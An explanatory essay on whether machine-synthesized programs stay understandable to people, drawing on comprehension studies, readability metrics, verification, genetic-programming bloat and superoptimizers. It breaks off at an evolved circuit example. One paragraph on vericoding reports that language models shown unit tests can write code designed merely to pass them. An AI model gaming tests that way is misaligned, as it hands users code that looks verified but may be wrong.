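# Whether machine-synthesized code stays legible to people as it grows

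## What does it mean to understand a program, and how do machines come to write them?

Program synthesis is the automatic production of computer programs from a statement of what they should do. The statement may be a set of examples, a score to maximize, a formula in logic or a request in plain English. Machines have produced small programs this way for decades, and with language models they now produce a good deal of ordinary software too. People who have to rely on such a program, repair it or build on it need some understanding of what it does. A program is legible to the extent that a person can use its text and documentation to predict what it will do, explain it, and change it without breaking it.

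Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python or C. A compiler translates that text into instructions for the processor. Assembly is a notation that lets people read those instructions one at a time, such as copying a value, adding two values, or jumping elsewhere if a result is zero. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Once a function called "average" exists, other code can use it by name, and a reader can usually skip the code inside it. Names, comments and blank lines are there for people and make no difference to the processor. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A specification states what the code must do on every input it may receive, either in prose or in a formal language precise enough for a machine to check.

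### One task, two programs

Suppose the task is to decide whether a positive whole number x is a power of two, that is, one of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The obvious method is to keep halving the number while it is even and then see whether 1 is left:

```
def power_of_two(x):
    while x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
    return x == 1
```

Starting from 8, the loop reaches 4, 2 and then 1, so the answer is yes. Starting from 12, it reaches 6 and then 3, which is odd and not 1, so the answer is no. The program is more or less the definition of a power of two.

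The other program is a single expression:

```
(x & (x-1)) == 0
```

The sign & lines up two numbers in binary and writes a 1 only in the columns where both have a 1. For 8 and 12 the working is:

```
 8 = 1000          12 = 1100
 7 = 0111          11 = 1011
 & = 0000           & = 1000
```

The result is zero for 8 and not for 12, as it should be, but two examples do not explain why. Subtracting 1 from x turns the rightmost 1 in its binary form into 0, turns every 0 to the right of that digit into 1, and leaves everything to its left alone. When & then combines x with x-1, the digits on the left stay the same because they match in both numbers. The rightmost 1 becomes 0, and the digits after it come out as 0 because x had zeros there. So the expression in brackets is x with its rightmost 1 removed. A power of two has exactly one 1 in binary, so removing it leaves zero. Any other positive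 number has at least one more 1, so the result is not zero.

On a 32-bit number the loop may have to halve 31 times, while the expression always takes a subtraction, an & and a comparison. The expression is shorter and faster, but explaining why it works takes a paragraph, while the loop needs only a sentence. Project Nayuki's *Some bit-twiddling functions explained*, a collection of such tricks, gives proofs along with its functions.

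Even the explanation of the trick can be slightly wrong. The first edition of *Hacker's Delight*, a handbook of arithmetic on binary digits, presented it as a test for powers of two without mentioning that zero also passes, since zero combined with anything under & is zero. The second edition says "a power of 2 or is 0". The loop also fails at zero, because half of zero is zero, which is even, so the loop never ends. Many readers would miss this, even though most would call the loop clear.

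### Readable, understood, tested, verified

Readability is how easy a program's text is to take in, judged from its surface. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students to score 100 snippets of Java code from 1 to 5. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and the researchers deliberately removed their context. They built an automatic score from simple local features of the text, and it predicted the students' average judgment better than a typical student did. Blank lines mattered more than comments. The score used no information about what the code was for, so its accuracy suggests that much of readability lies on the surface.

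Understanding goes deeper, and researchers have been slow to define it. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993), in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, tied it to relating a program's structures to human concepts about the world. The related article *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem* gives the example of a program that "reserves an airline seat". Someone who describes the program that way has understood something that a person reciting its conditions and function calls may not have. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and distinguishes what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended by it. With synthesized code, the question of what the author intended may have no answer. If a search procedure found the expression with &, no author chose the subtraction for a reason,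 and the search stopped when the answers came out right.

Code can be easy to read but hard to understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of four short lines, with sensible names, that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a web request. A developer who has never used that library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail, return nothing or have side effects. In the study, 63 developers said whether they understood particular snippets, and those who said yes answered questions to check. Across 444 such evaluations, none of 121 measures, including readability and complexity scores, correlated significantly with either claimed or actual understanding. Combining the measures helped somewhat, but not enough to be of practical use.

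This is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether machine-written code is legible, because the easy things to measure are the surface ones. The harder measurements have troubles of their own. Wyrich reports that the few studies comparing common ways of measuring comprehension mostly find that they do not correlate with one another. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 experiments and found that nine relied on people's opinions alone. Few of the experiments went as far as having people extend or rework a program, which is where safe change would show itself. (Oliveira and colleagues use "legibility" more narrowly, for visual matters such as spacing and indentation. The wider sense, which takes in prediction, explanation and change, is the one that matters for synthesized code.)

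A program can be readable and pass its tests but still be wrong. Suppose the tests for the power-of-two task require yes for 8 and 16 and no for 12 and 15. A program that checks whether x is divisible by 8 is easy to read and passes all four, but it gives the wrong answer for 1, 2, 4 and 24. A machine searching for any program that passes would accept it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, withheld unit tests (tests of single functions) from the language models they were evaluating because a model that sees the tests can easily design code to pass them all.

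Verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive check, that a program has a stated property. If there are few enough possible inputs, running the program on all of them is sufficient, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. There are about 4.3 billion positive 32-bit numbers, and an ordinary computer can try the & expression on all of them in well under an hour. This soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in tens of microseconds. Trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure, as a proof does.

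A person can verify a program without understanding it. Someone who runs the & expression on every 32-bit number will know that it is right but may not know why. Language models have made this more common. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair without anyone having to read the program. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages built for such proofs. Without special training, the models of September 2025 succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

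The value of a proof depends on the specification. For the power-of-two task, a program that always answers yes satisfies the reasonable-looking specification "the answer is yes whenever x is a power of two." No program can satisfy "yes for every power of two and no for every even number," since 2 is both. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes both faults, specifications that are too weak and too strong, and notes that most current systems rely on human inspection to catch them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) likewise warns that a specification may verify while being vacuous. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of trivial specifications when they inspected a sample of their own by hand. Verification therefore moves the need for legible text from the program to the specification, which is usually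 shorter, but somebody still has to read it and see what it leaves out.

### Three kinds of transparency

Much the same confusion surrounds machine-learning models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates three things people may mean when they call a model transparent, and these distinctions carry over to programs.

One sense of understanding a program is simulatability, which means that a person can take an input and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Both power-of-two programs can be simulated this way. Lipton notes that the size of a model and the amount of computation for one answer are separate obstacles, and in programs the two can differ greatly. A ten-line loop that runs a billion times is short but cannot be simulated by hand. A program of ten thousand lines may run only thirty of those lines for any one input. A person can also simulate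 a program without understanding why it works, since they could combine 12 with 11 by hand many times and never see what the subtraction is for.

Decomposability means that each part has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision tree in which one branch stands for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The halving loop is decomposable line by line, but the expression with & mostly isn't, because x-1 on its own has nothing to do with powers of two. A program built from unnamed, machine-invented functions will also lack decomposability unless someone works out what each function does.

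Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. Someone can understand that procedure and still not understand the model. For example, suppose a machine tries every sequence of instructions in order of length and returns the first that works. We would know where the program came from and why it is so short, but we might still not understand how it works. Lipton thought that even the procedure was obscure for neural networks. He adds that humans are transparent in none of the three ways, although they can offer explanations afterwards, which may not match the actual process.

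Lipton also argued that no class of model is interpretable by nature. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same caution applies to source code, which people tend to assume is readable because people invented it.

### Four ways in which machines write programs

Genetic programming is based on evolution. Langdon and colleagues (2008) describe the basic loop in *Genetic Programming*. The computer creates a population of random programs from a stock of basic operations, then runs each one and measures its fitness. It picks programs, favouring the fitter ones, alters or recombines them to make new ones, and repeats. According to *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, the user supplies the variables and constants, the basic functions, the fitness measure, some settings and a rule for stopping. Programs are rewarded only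 for their fitness score, which for the power-of-two task might be the number of correct answers on a hundred test numbers. A program that adds zero to x several times therefore scores as well as an otherwise identical one that does not. Evolved programs tend to accumulate such code, and researchers call this growth bloat.

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job as a given piece of code. The original, which Massalin built in 1987, searched by brute force, checking whether each possible instruction sequence up to a given length gave the right answers (Cox, 2008, *Superoptimizer*). It looked for the shortest equivalent program without regard to clarity, and Massalin reported in *Superoptimizer* that many of the programs it found were full of "convoluted bit-fiddling" and looked little like the code that had defined the task.

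Library learning starts from programs that already work. The system looks for fragments that recur across them, turns each into a function (called an abstraction), and adds the functions to the language in which it writes later programs. It is usually rewarded for a short total description, meaning the size of the new library plus the size of all the programs rewritten with it. Suppose x & (x-1), which has five symbols without the brackets, occurs in ten programs. The ten copies take up fifty symbols. If the system makes the expression a function, the library contains those five symbols once and each program uses two, one for the function's name and one for x, for a total of twenty-five. The total is the same whether the function is named "clear_rightmost_one" or "f17".

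Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections that include a great deal of human-written code, with its names, comments and indentation. Further training often rewards the model for code that passes tests, and sometimes for answers that human raters prefer. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a task is done. The vericoding experiment used a simpler loop: the model filled in the missing code and proof, the checker returned its error messages, and the model tried again, up to five times on most tasks. Such a loop ends when the check passes. The code is legible mainly because the model imitates human code, and to some extent because raters like tidy answers or users ask for them. Language models are the exception among the four because their programs usually look like something a colleague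 might have written. As the cookie example showed, looking familiar is a matter of readability.

Small synthesized programs are often legible, or become so with a page of explanation. Cox quotes a program of Massalin's that finds the sign of a number in three instructions, and says that a person can check such sequences by analysis. It is much less clear whether larger programs stay legible. Dijkstra thought that any two things differing by a factor of a hundred were "utterly incomparable", and that programmers persistently refused to believe it. Besides the added length, heavier optimization removes the intermediate steps that a reader relies on, and invented functions replace a shared vocabulary with one that nobody has learned. How these changes affect legibility, separately and together, is partly an empirical question, and the first thing to establish is how much code of any origin a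 person can take in.

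## How much code can a person understand?

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only a handful of unrelated items, and a twenty-line function has more parts than that. Programmers get round the limit by grouping lines into one unit and thinking of it by a label, which psychologists call chunking. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, give an example from an operating system. Some lines fetch the next job from a queue, others start it, others watch the clock, and the last few remove the job when its time is up. A programmer who has seen this arrangement before recognises a round-robin scheduler, which gives each job a turn, and can stop thinking about the lines. The programmer can then group the scheduler with other units under a wider label, such as the management of running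 programs.

How much code a person can keep in mind therefore depends on what they already know. A reader who has never seen a scheduler has to remember the separate steps or keep going back to them. Similarly, a newcomer sees x & (x-1) as a subtraction followed by a strange operation on digits, but someone who has followed the explanation can treat it as a single item, "x without its rightmost 1".

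### Reading upwards and guessing downwards

Programmers reading completely new code tend to start from the individual lines. Pennington (1986) studied this in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, using programs of about 200 lines. Her readers first worked out the order of events, such as which parts repeat and which run only under some condition, and usually worked out the program's purpose later. Von Mayrhauser and Vans illustrate this second step with the line "pcboards = pcboards - sold", which a reader first sees as a subtraction and then as a drop in the stock of circuit boards after a sale. The step depends heavily on the names, since "a = a - b" would give the reader no clue to the purpose, although experiments on naming have had mixed results.

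Ruven Brooks described understanding as working in the opposite direction. In his model, a reader starts with a broad guess about the whole program ("this keeps track of stock") and breaks it into narrower ones ("then something must subtract sales") until some piece of code fits. Beacons, which are features that reveal the code's purpose, speed this up. For example, code that swaps two values inside a loop suggests sorting. Brooks listed three ways for guesses to fail. The reader may find no code that supports a guess, one piece of code that fits several guesses, or code that no guess explains.

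Elliot Soloway and his colleagues studied the knowledge behind the guesses. Experienced programmers know a stock of standard solutions, which Soloway called plans, and they expect other programmers to follow certain conventions. For example, a program should contain no dead code (code that has no effect), it should test only for conditions that can be true, and no piece of code should do two jobs in a way that is hard to notice. Experts understood code that matched their plans significantly better than code that did not, and they too struggled with unconventional algorithms. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold point out in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)* that a program can communicate with a reader as well as produce a result when it runs. A superoptimizer works only on the result, so nothing makes it follow these conventions. It may make one instruction do two jobs, for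 example, because that is a good way to shorten a program.

In practice, people move in both directions. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed programmers reading line by line, spotting a beacon, guessing the code's purpose, searching for the rest of the pattern, and returning to line-by-line reading when they met something they did not recognise.

### When one purpose is in several places

Chunking works best when related lines are next to each other, but often they are not. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) studied programs in which the code for a single purpose is spread over distant places, and warned that a maintainer who relies only on local clues can make mistakes.

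Suppose a shop's program stores prices in cents so that it can work in whole numbers. The code that accepts a price multiplies it by 100, and a report added years later in another file divides by 100. A maintainer who sees only the report might think the division is a percentage calculation or a mistake and remove it. To understand either line, the maintainer has to know about the other, but the code doesn't link them.

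Brade, Guzdial and colleagues (1992) found in *Whorf* that programmers search for related but distant parts of a program only as they need them. Few people have time to read everything first, but a programmer who doesn't know that a second part exists won't search for it. Brade and colleagues built a tool to make these connections visible. Scoring synthesized programs only on their output does not reward keeping related code together, so these programs could easily contain more distant connections than people would choose to write.

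### What experiments have measured

Programmers spend much of their working day understanding code. In a field study that Wyrich summarises, Xia and colleagues recorded 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 professionals at two IT companies in China, including their use of web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools. Comprehension took about 58% of their time, with senior developers spending a smaller share than junior ones. An earlier estimate of about 70% counted even mouse drifting as understanding, so the figure depends on the definition. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% across 34 program changes, with wide variation. In interviews for *GazePrinter* (2026), 14 participants said they would need hours to understand a new codebase and 8 said days, though half gave no size for the code they had in mind.

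Controlled experiments have mostly used much less code than these people work with. Von Mayrhauser and Vans counted only one experiment on programs of more than 40,000 lines. Thirty years later, *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) tabulated 16 earlier studies, most of which showed each participant pieces of 70 lines or fewer. None of these experiments directly shows how well one person can understand a program of half a million lines.

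Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow to show which areas of the brain are active, limits studies to small pieces of code. Siegmund, Apel and colleagues explain that the code had to fit on a small screen inside the scanner and that each task had to take between 30 and 120 seconds. In *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the first fMRI study of programmers, Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues gave people short snippets with obscured names, so that they had to work out what the code did from its individual lines. The areas that became active are involved in language, problem solving and working memory, according to *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues, 2017). Wyrich reports that beacons lowered brain activity, which fits the idea that they save the reader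 work.

Peitek, Apel and colleagues, in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned the brains of 19 students as they read snippets of up to 30 lines. By Chin and Holmes's account, longer snippets were harder to understand. The number of separate paths through the code tracked mental load but not how well people understood the code. Hao (2025), in *NRevisit*, used eye movements to count how often 35 programmers looked back at each region of the code. These counts correlated at between 0.91 and 0.99 with mental load measured by electrodes on the scalp. Because each score is specific to one reader and one piece of code, it doesn't assume a typical programmer, but it can't be calculated for a program that nobody has read yet.

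Companies want a number they can compute from the code alone. A widely used one is Cognitive Complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017. It adds a point for each structure that interrupts the top-to-bottom flow of a program, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points when one sits inside another. A loop with one condition inside it scores three points, one for the loop and two for the condition. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, tested the score against data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or -1 a perfect one.

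| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Sign expected if the score works | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | positive | 0.54 | -0.03 to 0.94 |
| Readers' ratings (higher is easier) | 4 | 203 | negative | -0.29 | -0.57 to -0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | negative | -0.13 | -0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | negative | 0.00 | -0.20 to 0.20 |

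People take longer to read code with a high complexity score, but there is little sign that they understand it less well in the end. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for the difficulty by spending more time. That may hold for a snippet, where the extra time is short, but in a large program the extra minutes add up and people stop reading.

The score can also be lower for code that is harder to understand, which matters for synthesized code. The halving loop for powers of two gets one point, while the & expression gets none because it contains no loop or condition, even though it needs a paragraph of explanation.

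Length may account for part of what such scores measure. Chin and Holmes measured 604,000 methods (functions that belong to larger units of code) in 49 large open-source projects. The usual measures of complexity were highly correlated with the number of lines, which most experiments hold roughly constant. Even among methods of similar length, the measures varied a lot, and a small sample could easily give a misleading result. Methods with several comments averaged 27 to 41 lines, depending on the language, against 10 to 14 for methods with none. Chin and Holmes infer that programmers add comments where code is hard to follow, but they did not test readers. They assume that somebody understood the code because these projects review changes before accepting them. That is plausible for the projects they chose but would be a poor assumption about code accepted without review.

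The way researchers measure understanding also affects what they find. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, had five experienced engineers rank eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines by difficulty. After each round, the engineers saw one another's reasons anonymously and could change their minds. They agreed on 13 of the 28 possible pairs at first and on 21 after three rounds. The researchers then gave the same methods to 44 students and checked which measurements produced a similar ranking. The best match was the time students took to predict a method's output for a given input, with a correlation of 0.86. Students' own difficulty ratings had correlations of 0.50 and 0.64. Accuracy on questions about the form of the code, such as whether a certain name appeared in a condition, had a correlation of -0.37, which is in the wrong direction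 but may not be meaningful.

Eight methods is a very small sample, and the standard of comparison was still an opinion, though a careful one. The result also appears to conflict with several experiments in Chin and Holmes's review, which found that time did not correlate with correct answers and depended more on the person than on the code. Averaging over 44 students probably explains much of the difference, since it evens out fast and slow readers, and Arvan and colleagues did find weaker correlations for individual students. Time to predict an output may therefore be a reasonable way to compare programs, but a much weaker sign of whether a particular reader has understood one of them.

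### What readability scores learn

Readability models such as Buse and Weimer's start from people's ratings of code snippets. Researchers describe each snippet with numbers, such as the average line length or the number of names per line, and a learning program looks for the combination that best reproduces the average ratings. Buse and Weimer used 27 such numbers, although their snippets had only 4 to 11 lines.

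With so many features and so little code, different analyses give different answers. Chin and Holmes report that Posnett and colleagues reanalyzed the same ratings and found that three measures were enough: length, the disorder in the choice of symbols, and a count of operations and the values they act on. They also found that the original model did not work well on snippets longer than seven lines. Dorn and colleagues collected ratings from more than 5,000 people, and only average line width predicted them across three programming languages. Less readable code in that study was 2.2 times as likely to contain defects, so the ratings have some practical value. However, Fakhoury and colleagues found that four existing models failed to register changes that developers had labelled as readability improvements.

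This procedure does not test whether raters can say what a snippet does, and experiments that measured both ratings and comprehension show that one can change without the other. Börstler and Paech found that comments raised readability ratings without improving comprehension. When Sampaio and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found the reverse. In a partial replication by Nielebock and colleagues, participants thought the comments had helped them, but the comments made no difference to their results.

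One of the eight methods in Arvan and colleagues' study shows how a reader can go wrong. It comes from libGDX, a library for making games, and works out the angle of the line from the origin to a point (x, y). It begins:

```
float n = y / x;
if (n != n)
    n = (y == x ? 1f : -1f);
```

The lines are short, with few names on each, which is what Buse and Weimer's raters liked. The second line checks whether n is different from itself. Computers represent the result of an undefined division, such as zero by zero, with a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which does not equal itself, so this detects a failed division. A reader who doesn't know about NaN could reasonably decide that the third line never runs and delete the second and third lines. If x and y are both infinite, which can happen when a calculation overflows, the third line sets n to 1 and the method returns 45 degrees.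 Without those two lines, later checks treat the point as lying straight above the origin and the method returns 90 degrees, though tests on ordinary finite numbers would still pass.

The layout did not mislead the five engineers, who each ranked this method hardest or second hardest of the eight, one of them in a tie. A programmer who relies on the convention that a test must sometimes succeed would also stop at the second line and look for the reason. That convention is much less useful for evolved programs, which tend to collect code that does nothing. A strange test in such a program may be essential or useless, and the reader has to work out which.

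### Half a million lines

Code inspection is a formal review in which people read a program closely to find defects. *Design and Code Inspections* (1976) reported 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in a sample of inspected code than in a sample that had gone through a less formal walk-through. Inspection records are the best evidence about reading speed. One analysis covered 371 and 246 programs written under the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work. It found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, catching more than half of the defects in the code. An article on CMCrossroads, reporting a case study by a company that sells review tools, recommends staying below 500 lines an hour. It also recommends limiting each review to 200 lines, with an absolute maximum of 400, though people sometimes quote these sizes as hourly speeds.

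Two hundred to 400 lines an hour is therefore a fair range for careful reading. For a program of 500,000 lines the sum is:

```
500,000 lines / 400 lines an hour = 1,250 hours
500,000 lines / 200 lines an hour = 2,500 hours
```

Few people can read closely for eight hours a day. At four hours a day and 250 working days a year, one reading takes 1.25 to 2.5 years. By the end, the reader will have forgotten much of the beginning, and the program will have changed. The median project among Chin and Holmes's 49, a Google communications library called gRPC, received about 7,100 sets of changes from 229 people in two years.

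The estimate is probably too low for some synthesized code. These rates come from code that people wrote, with names and familiar patterns, and from reviewers who were looking for mistakes rather than trying to learn a program well enough to rebuild it. Code as dense as the & expression could take several minutes a line.

People can work on a large program without reading all of it because programmers divide it into modules, each with an interface, a short statement of what the module needs and what it guarantees. If a program has 500 modules of 1,000 lines each, with 50-line interfaces, someone can get an overview by reading all the interfaces. These total 25,000 lines, a twentieth of the program, and take between 63 and 125 hours to read. Someone who wants to change one module that relies on ten others can read that module and the ten interfaces. That is 1,500 lines, about 1/330 of the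 program, and takes about four to seven and a half hours.

These savings depend on the interfaces being accurate and complete. In the shop example, the report's interface would have to mention that prices are in cents. If it did not, reading it would take less time but leave the maintainer just as wrong. Heavy optimization can also remove the boundaries between modules, because the fastest code sometimes merges the work of two modules that a person would have kept apart.

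Modularity fails most expensively when the pieces have no usable descriptions, as with functions that a machine has extracted and given names like "f17". The reader must then open each function, and the functions it calls, and so on down. If every function has 20 lines and calls three others, and this continues for five levels below the first, with no function appearing twice, there are 364 functions to read:

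```
1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 functions
364 x 20 lines = 7,280 lines
```

At inspection speed that takes 18 to 36 hours. With accurate descriptions, the reader would need only the first 20 lines and three descriptions, which might take ten minutes. Sharing functions reduces the total because a reader has to understand each one only once. Library learning produces a lot of sharing, but the reader has to remember what each shared function does. Unless somebody gives the function a meaningful label, the reader has to hold its name and list of steps in working memory.

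## Why do programs evolved by trial and selection become hard to read?

Even a very small example shows that evolved programs accumulate code with no effect because of the way evolution builds them.

### One round of evolution

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. The expression x + x*x becomes a tree with an addition at the top, x on one branch, and a multiplication with two more x's below it on the other. With each operation written before what it acts on, the tree is (+ x (* x x)). It has five parts, counting every operation, variable and constant.

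Suppose nobody knows this expression, only that inputs of 1, 2 and 3 should give 2, 6 and 12. The computer starts with perhaps a hundred random trees, two of which are (* x x) and (+ x x). It runs each tree on the three inputs and adds up the errors. The first tree gives 1, 4 and 9, so its total error is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The second gives 2, 4 and 6, so its total error is 0 + 2 + 6 = 8. Neither is right, but both are probably better than most random trees, so they have a good chance of becoming parents. A common method of selection is the tournament, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and keeps the best.

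Crossover then picks a random point in each parent and swaps the branches it finds there. If it picks the whole of the first tree and the last x of the second, the result is:

```
parents:    (* x x)     (+ x x)
children:   x           (+ x (* x x))
```

The second child gives the right output for all three inputs. The first is just x, with an error of 14. Mutation needs only one parent. The computer replaces a random branch of that parent with a new random one. The computer fills a new generation with such children and repeats the process until a program is good enough or time runs out.

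### Code without effect

The following tree has 13 parts and gives the same answers as the five-part one:

```
(+ (+ x (* x x)) (* (- x x) (+ x 3)))
```

If a branch of an evolved program multiplies an expression by x minus x, the branch always equals zero and adds nothing to the result. Researchers call code that has no effect an intron, a term borrowed from genetics. A reader can spot the zero quickly in this example. In a tree of 300 parts, the zero may be the difference between two large branches that look nothing alike but always give the same value.

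Researchers began to notice bloat in the early 1990s. The average program in a population often stayed about the same size for some generations and then grew quickly. Growth that improves fitness doesn't count as bloat. The correct program in the example had to be larger than its parents, so its extra size wasn't bloat.

Researchers have offered competing explanations. McPhee and Miller argue that idle code protects a program's children. A random change to the five-part tree will almost certainly spoil it. In the 13-part tree, three of the 13 places where a change could fall are inside (+ x 3), where it makes no difference. Programs with plenty of idle code therefore have more children that work as well as they do. Soule and Foster pointed out that idle code tends to sit low in the tree, in small branches. Crossover can replace such a branch without lowering the program's score, and the new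 branch is larger on average, so the child grows.

In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs to steer an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection for fitness, and traced the programs' growth to selection. They argued that once improvements become rare, a search mostly finds other programs with the same score as those it already has, and far more of these are long than short. The total number of possible programs rises quickly with length. Four arithmetic operations, the variable x and the constant 1 can form 16 trees of three parts, 256 of five and 5,120 of seven. For many simple kinds of program, the fraction that computes any particular function becomes roughly constant as length increases, so the number of ways to write that function grows about as fast as the total.

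*The Evolution of Size and Shape* reports, based on tests, that the protection theory is incomplete, and attributes bloat mainly to this surplus of long programs. If that is right, bloat can occur in any search among programs of varying length, with or without crossover, unless something biases the search towards short ones.

Dignum and Poli later proposed an explanation based on how crossover changes program sizes. In the example, two parents with three parts each produced children with one and five. A swap can't change the total number of parts, but it spreads the sizes out, and repeated swaps produce many tiny programs. These can hardly solve anything, so selection drops them and the average size goes up.

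Nobody has yet settled how much each cause contributes.

### The size equation

All of these explanations have to fit one equation. Crossover of this kind leaves the average size unchanged, give or take chance, so a lasting change in average size must come from the choice of parents. When a program's chance of being a parent is proportional to its fitness, the equation is:

```
expected change in mean size = covariance of size and fitness / mean fitness
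```

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise together. To compute it for size and fitness, one multiplies each program's difference from the mean size by its difference from the mean fitness, then averages the products. Poli and McPhee (2013) show in *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy* how the equation relates to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of any trait.

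Take three programs, with higher fitness now meaning better:

| Size | Fitness | Size minus mean | Fitness minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | -5 | -1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| 15 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean: 10 | Mean: 11 | | | Mean: 5 |

Suppose three programs have sizes 5, 10 and 15 and fitnesses 10, 10 and 13, and each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The covariance of size and fitness is 5 and the mean fitness is 11, so the mean size should rise by 5/11, from 10 to about 10.45. Calculating the new mean directly gives the same answer. The programs' chances of becoming a parent are 10/33, 10/33 and 13/33, and (5 x 10 + 10 x 10 + 15 x 13) / 33 is about 10.45. If every generation added as much, the mean would be about 55 after a hundred generations.

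The equation doesn't distinguish useful growth from bloat. Every part of the program of size 15 may contribute to its higher fitness, or only five parts may be useful while the other ten do nothing.

It does show how to stop the growth. Parsimony pressure, probably the most common remedy, subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness in proportion to its size. The penalty that holds the mean still is the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the variance is (25 + 0 + 25) / 3, or about 16.7, and 5 divided by 16.7 is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 times the size gives:

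```
 size  5:   10 - 1.5 = 8.5
 size 10:   10 - 3.0 = 7.0
 size 15:   13 - 4.5 = 8.5

 new mean size = (5 x 8.5 + 10 x 7.0 + 15 x 8.5) / 24 = 10
```

There is a drawback even with three programs. The fittest program's chance of being picked at each draw of a parent falls from 39% to 35%, the same as that of the smallest, which solves the task less well.

If the penalty on program size is fixed in advance, too small a value lets bloat continue, and too large a value fills the population with tiny, useless programs. Poli and McPhee instead adjusted the penalty during the run, which kept the average size under tight control even when they let it grow in some phases and forced it to shrink in others. But their method controlled only length, and a program of ten parts can still contain an expression that always equals zero without looking like it.

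### How much of an evolved program does the work?

In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) evolved formulas for five prediction tasks based on real data, such as the strength of concrete. They made 30 runs, each with 100 programs, 100 generations and no limit on program size. They then used a computer to simplify the resulting trees. The method records the output of every branch of a tree on the training data, finds branches with the same outputs, and repeatedly replaces the largest with the smallest equivalent. It can match 3x with x + x + x, even when they are in different parts of the tree.

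On average, the stripped programs were a third to a half as long as the evolved ones. Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried an approximate version, which merges branches whose outputs are close but not identical. That made programs 10 to 20 times shorter and improved the average program's score. But the best program in each population, which is the one somebody would use, got worse. In one of their examples, the rougher approximations reduced the best program to a single variable or constant.

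Their runs also bear on the theories of bloat. They expected programs to grow more with frequent crossover, but the programs grew more with frequent mutation. They inferred that mutation does more damage and that idle code protects against it. Another possible explanation is that mutation inserted new branches larger than those it cut out.

One limit of stripping is that "the same outputs" means the same on the training data, which doesn't prove they would be the same on every input. For example, a tool that compared outputs only on ordinary numbers would remove the test "n != n" from the libGDX method.

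The part of an evolved program that affects its output can also be too big to read. Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues note in *Less is More* (2022) that several methods in SRBench, a benchmark for programs that find formulas to fit data, produce formulas of more than 100 parts on average. Based on their experience, including work with clinicians, they consider these too large to interpret. A 300-part formula cut to a third of its size would still have 100 parts. Banzhaf and Bakurov argue that shorter programs are easier to understand, which is likely, but they did not test this with readers.

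### A circuit that its maker could not explain

Some evolved designs are hard to explain even after the parts that do nothing are removed. The best-known case is a hardware circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved in the mid-1990s to tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings. Evolution could use a block of 100 cells but had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip and scored how well it separated the tones.

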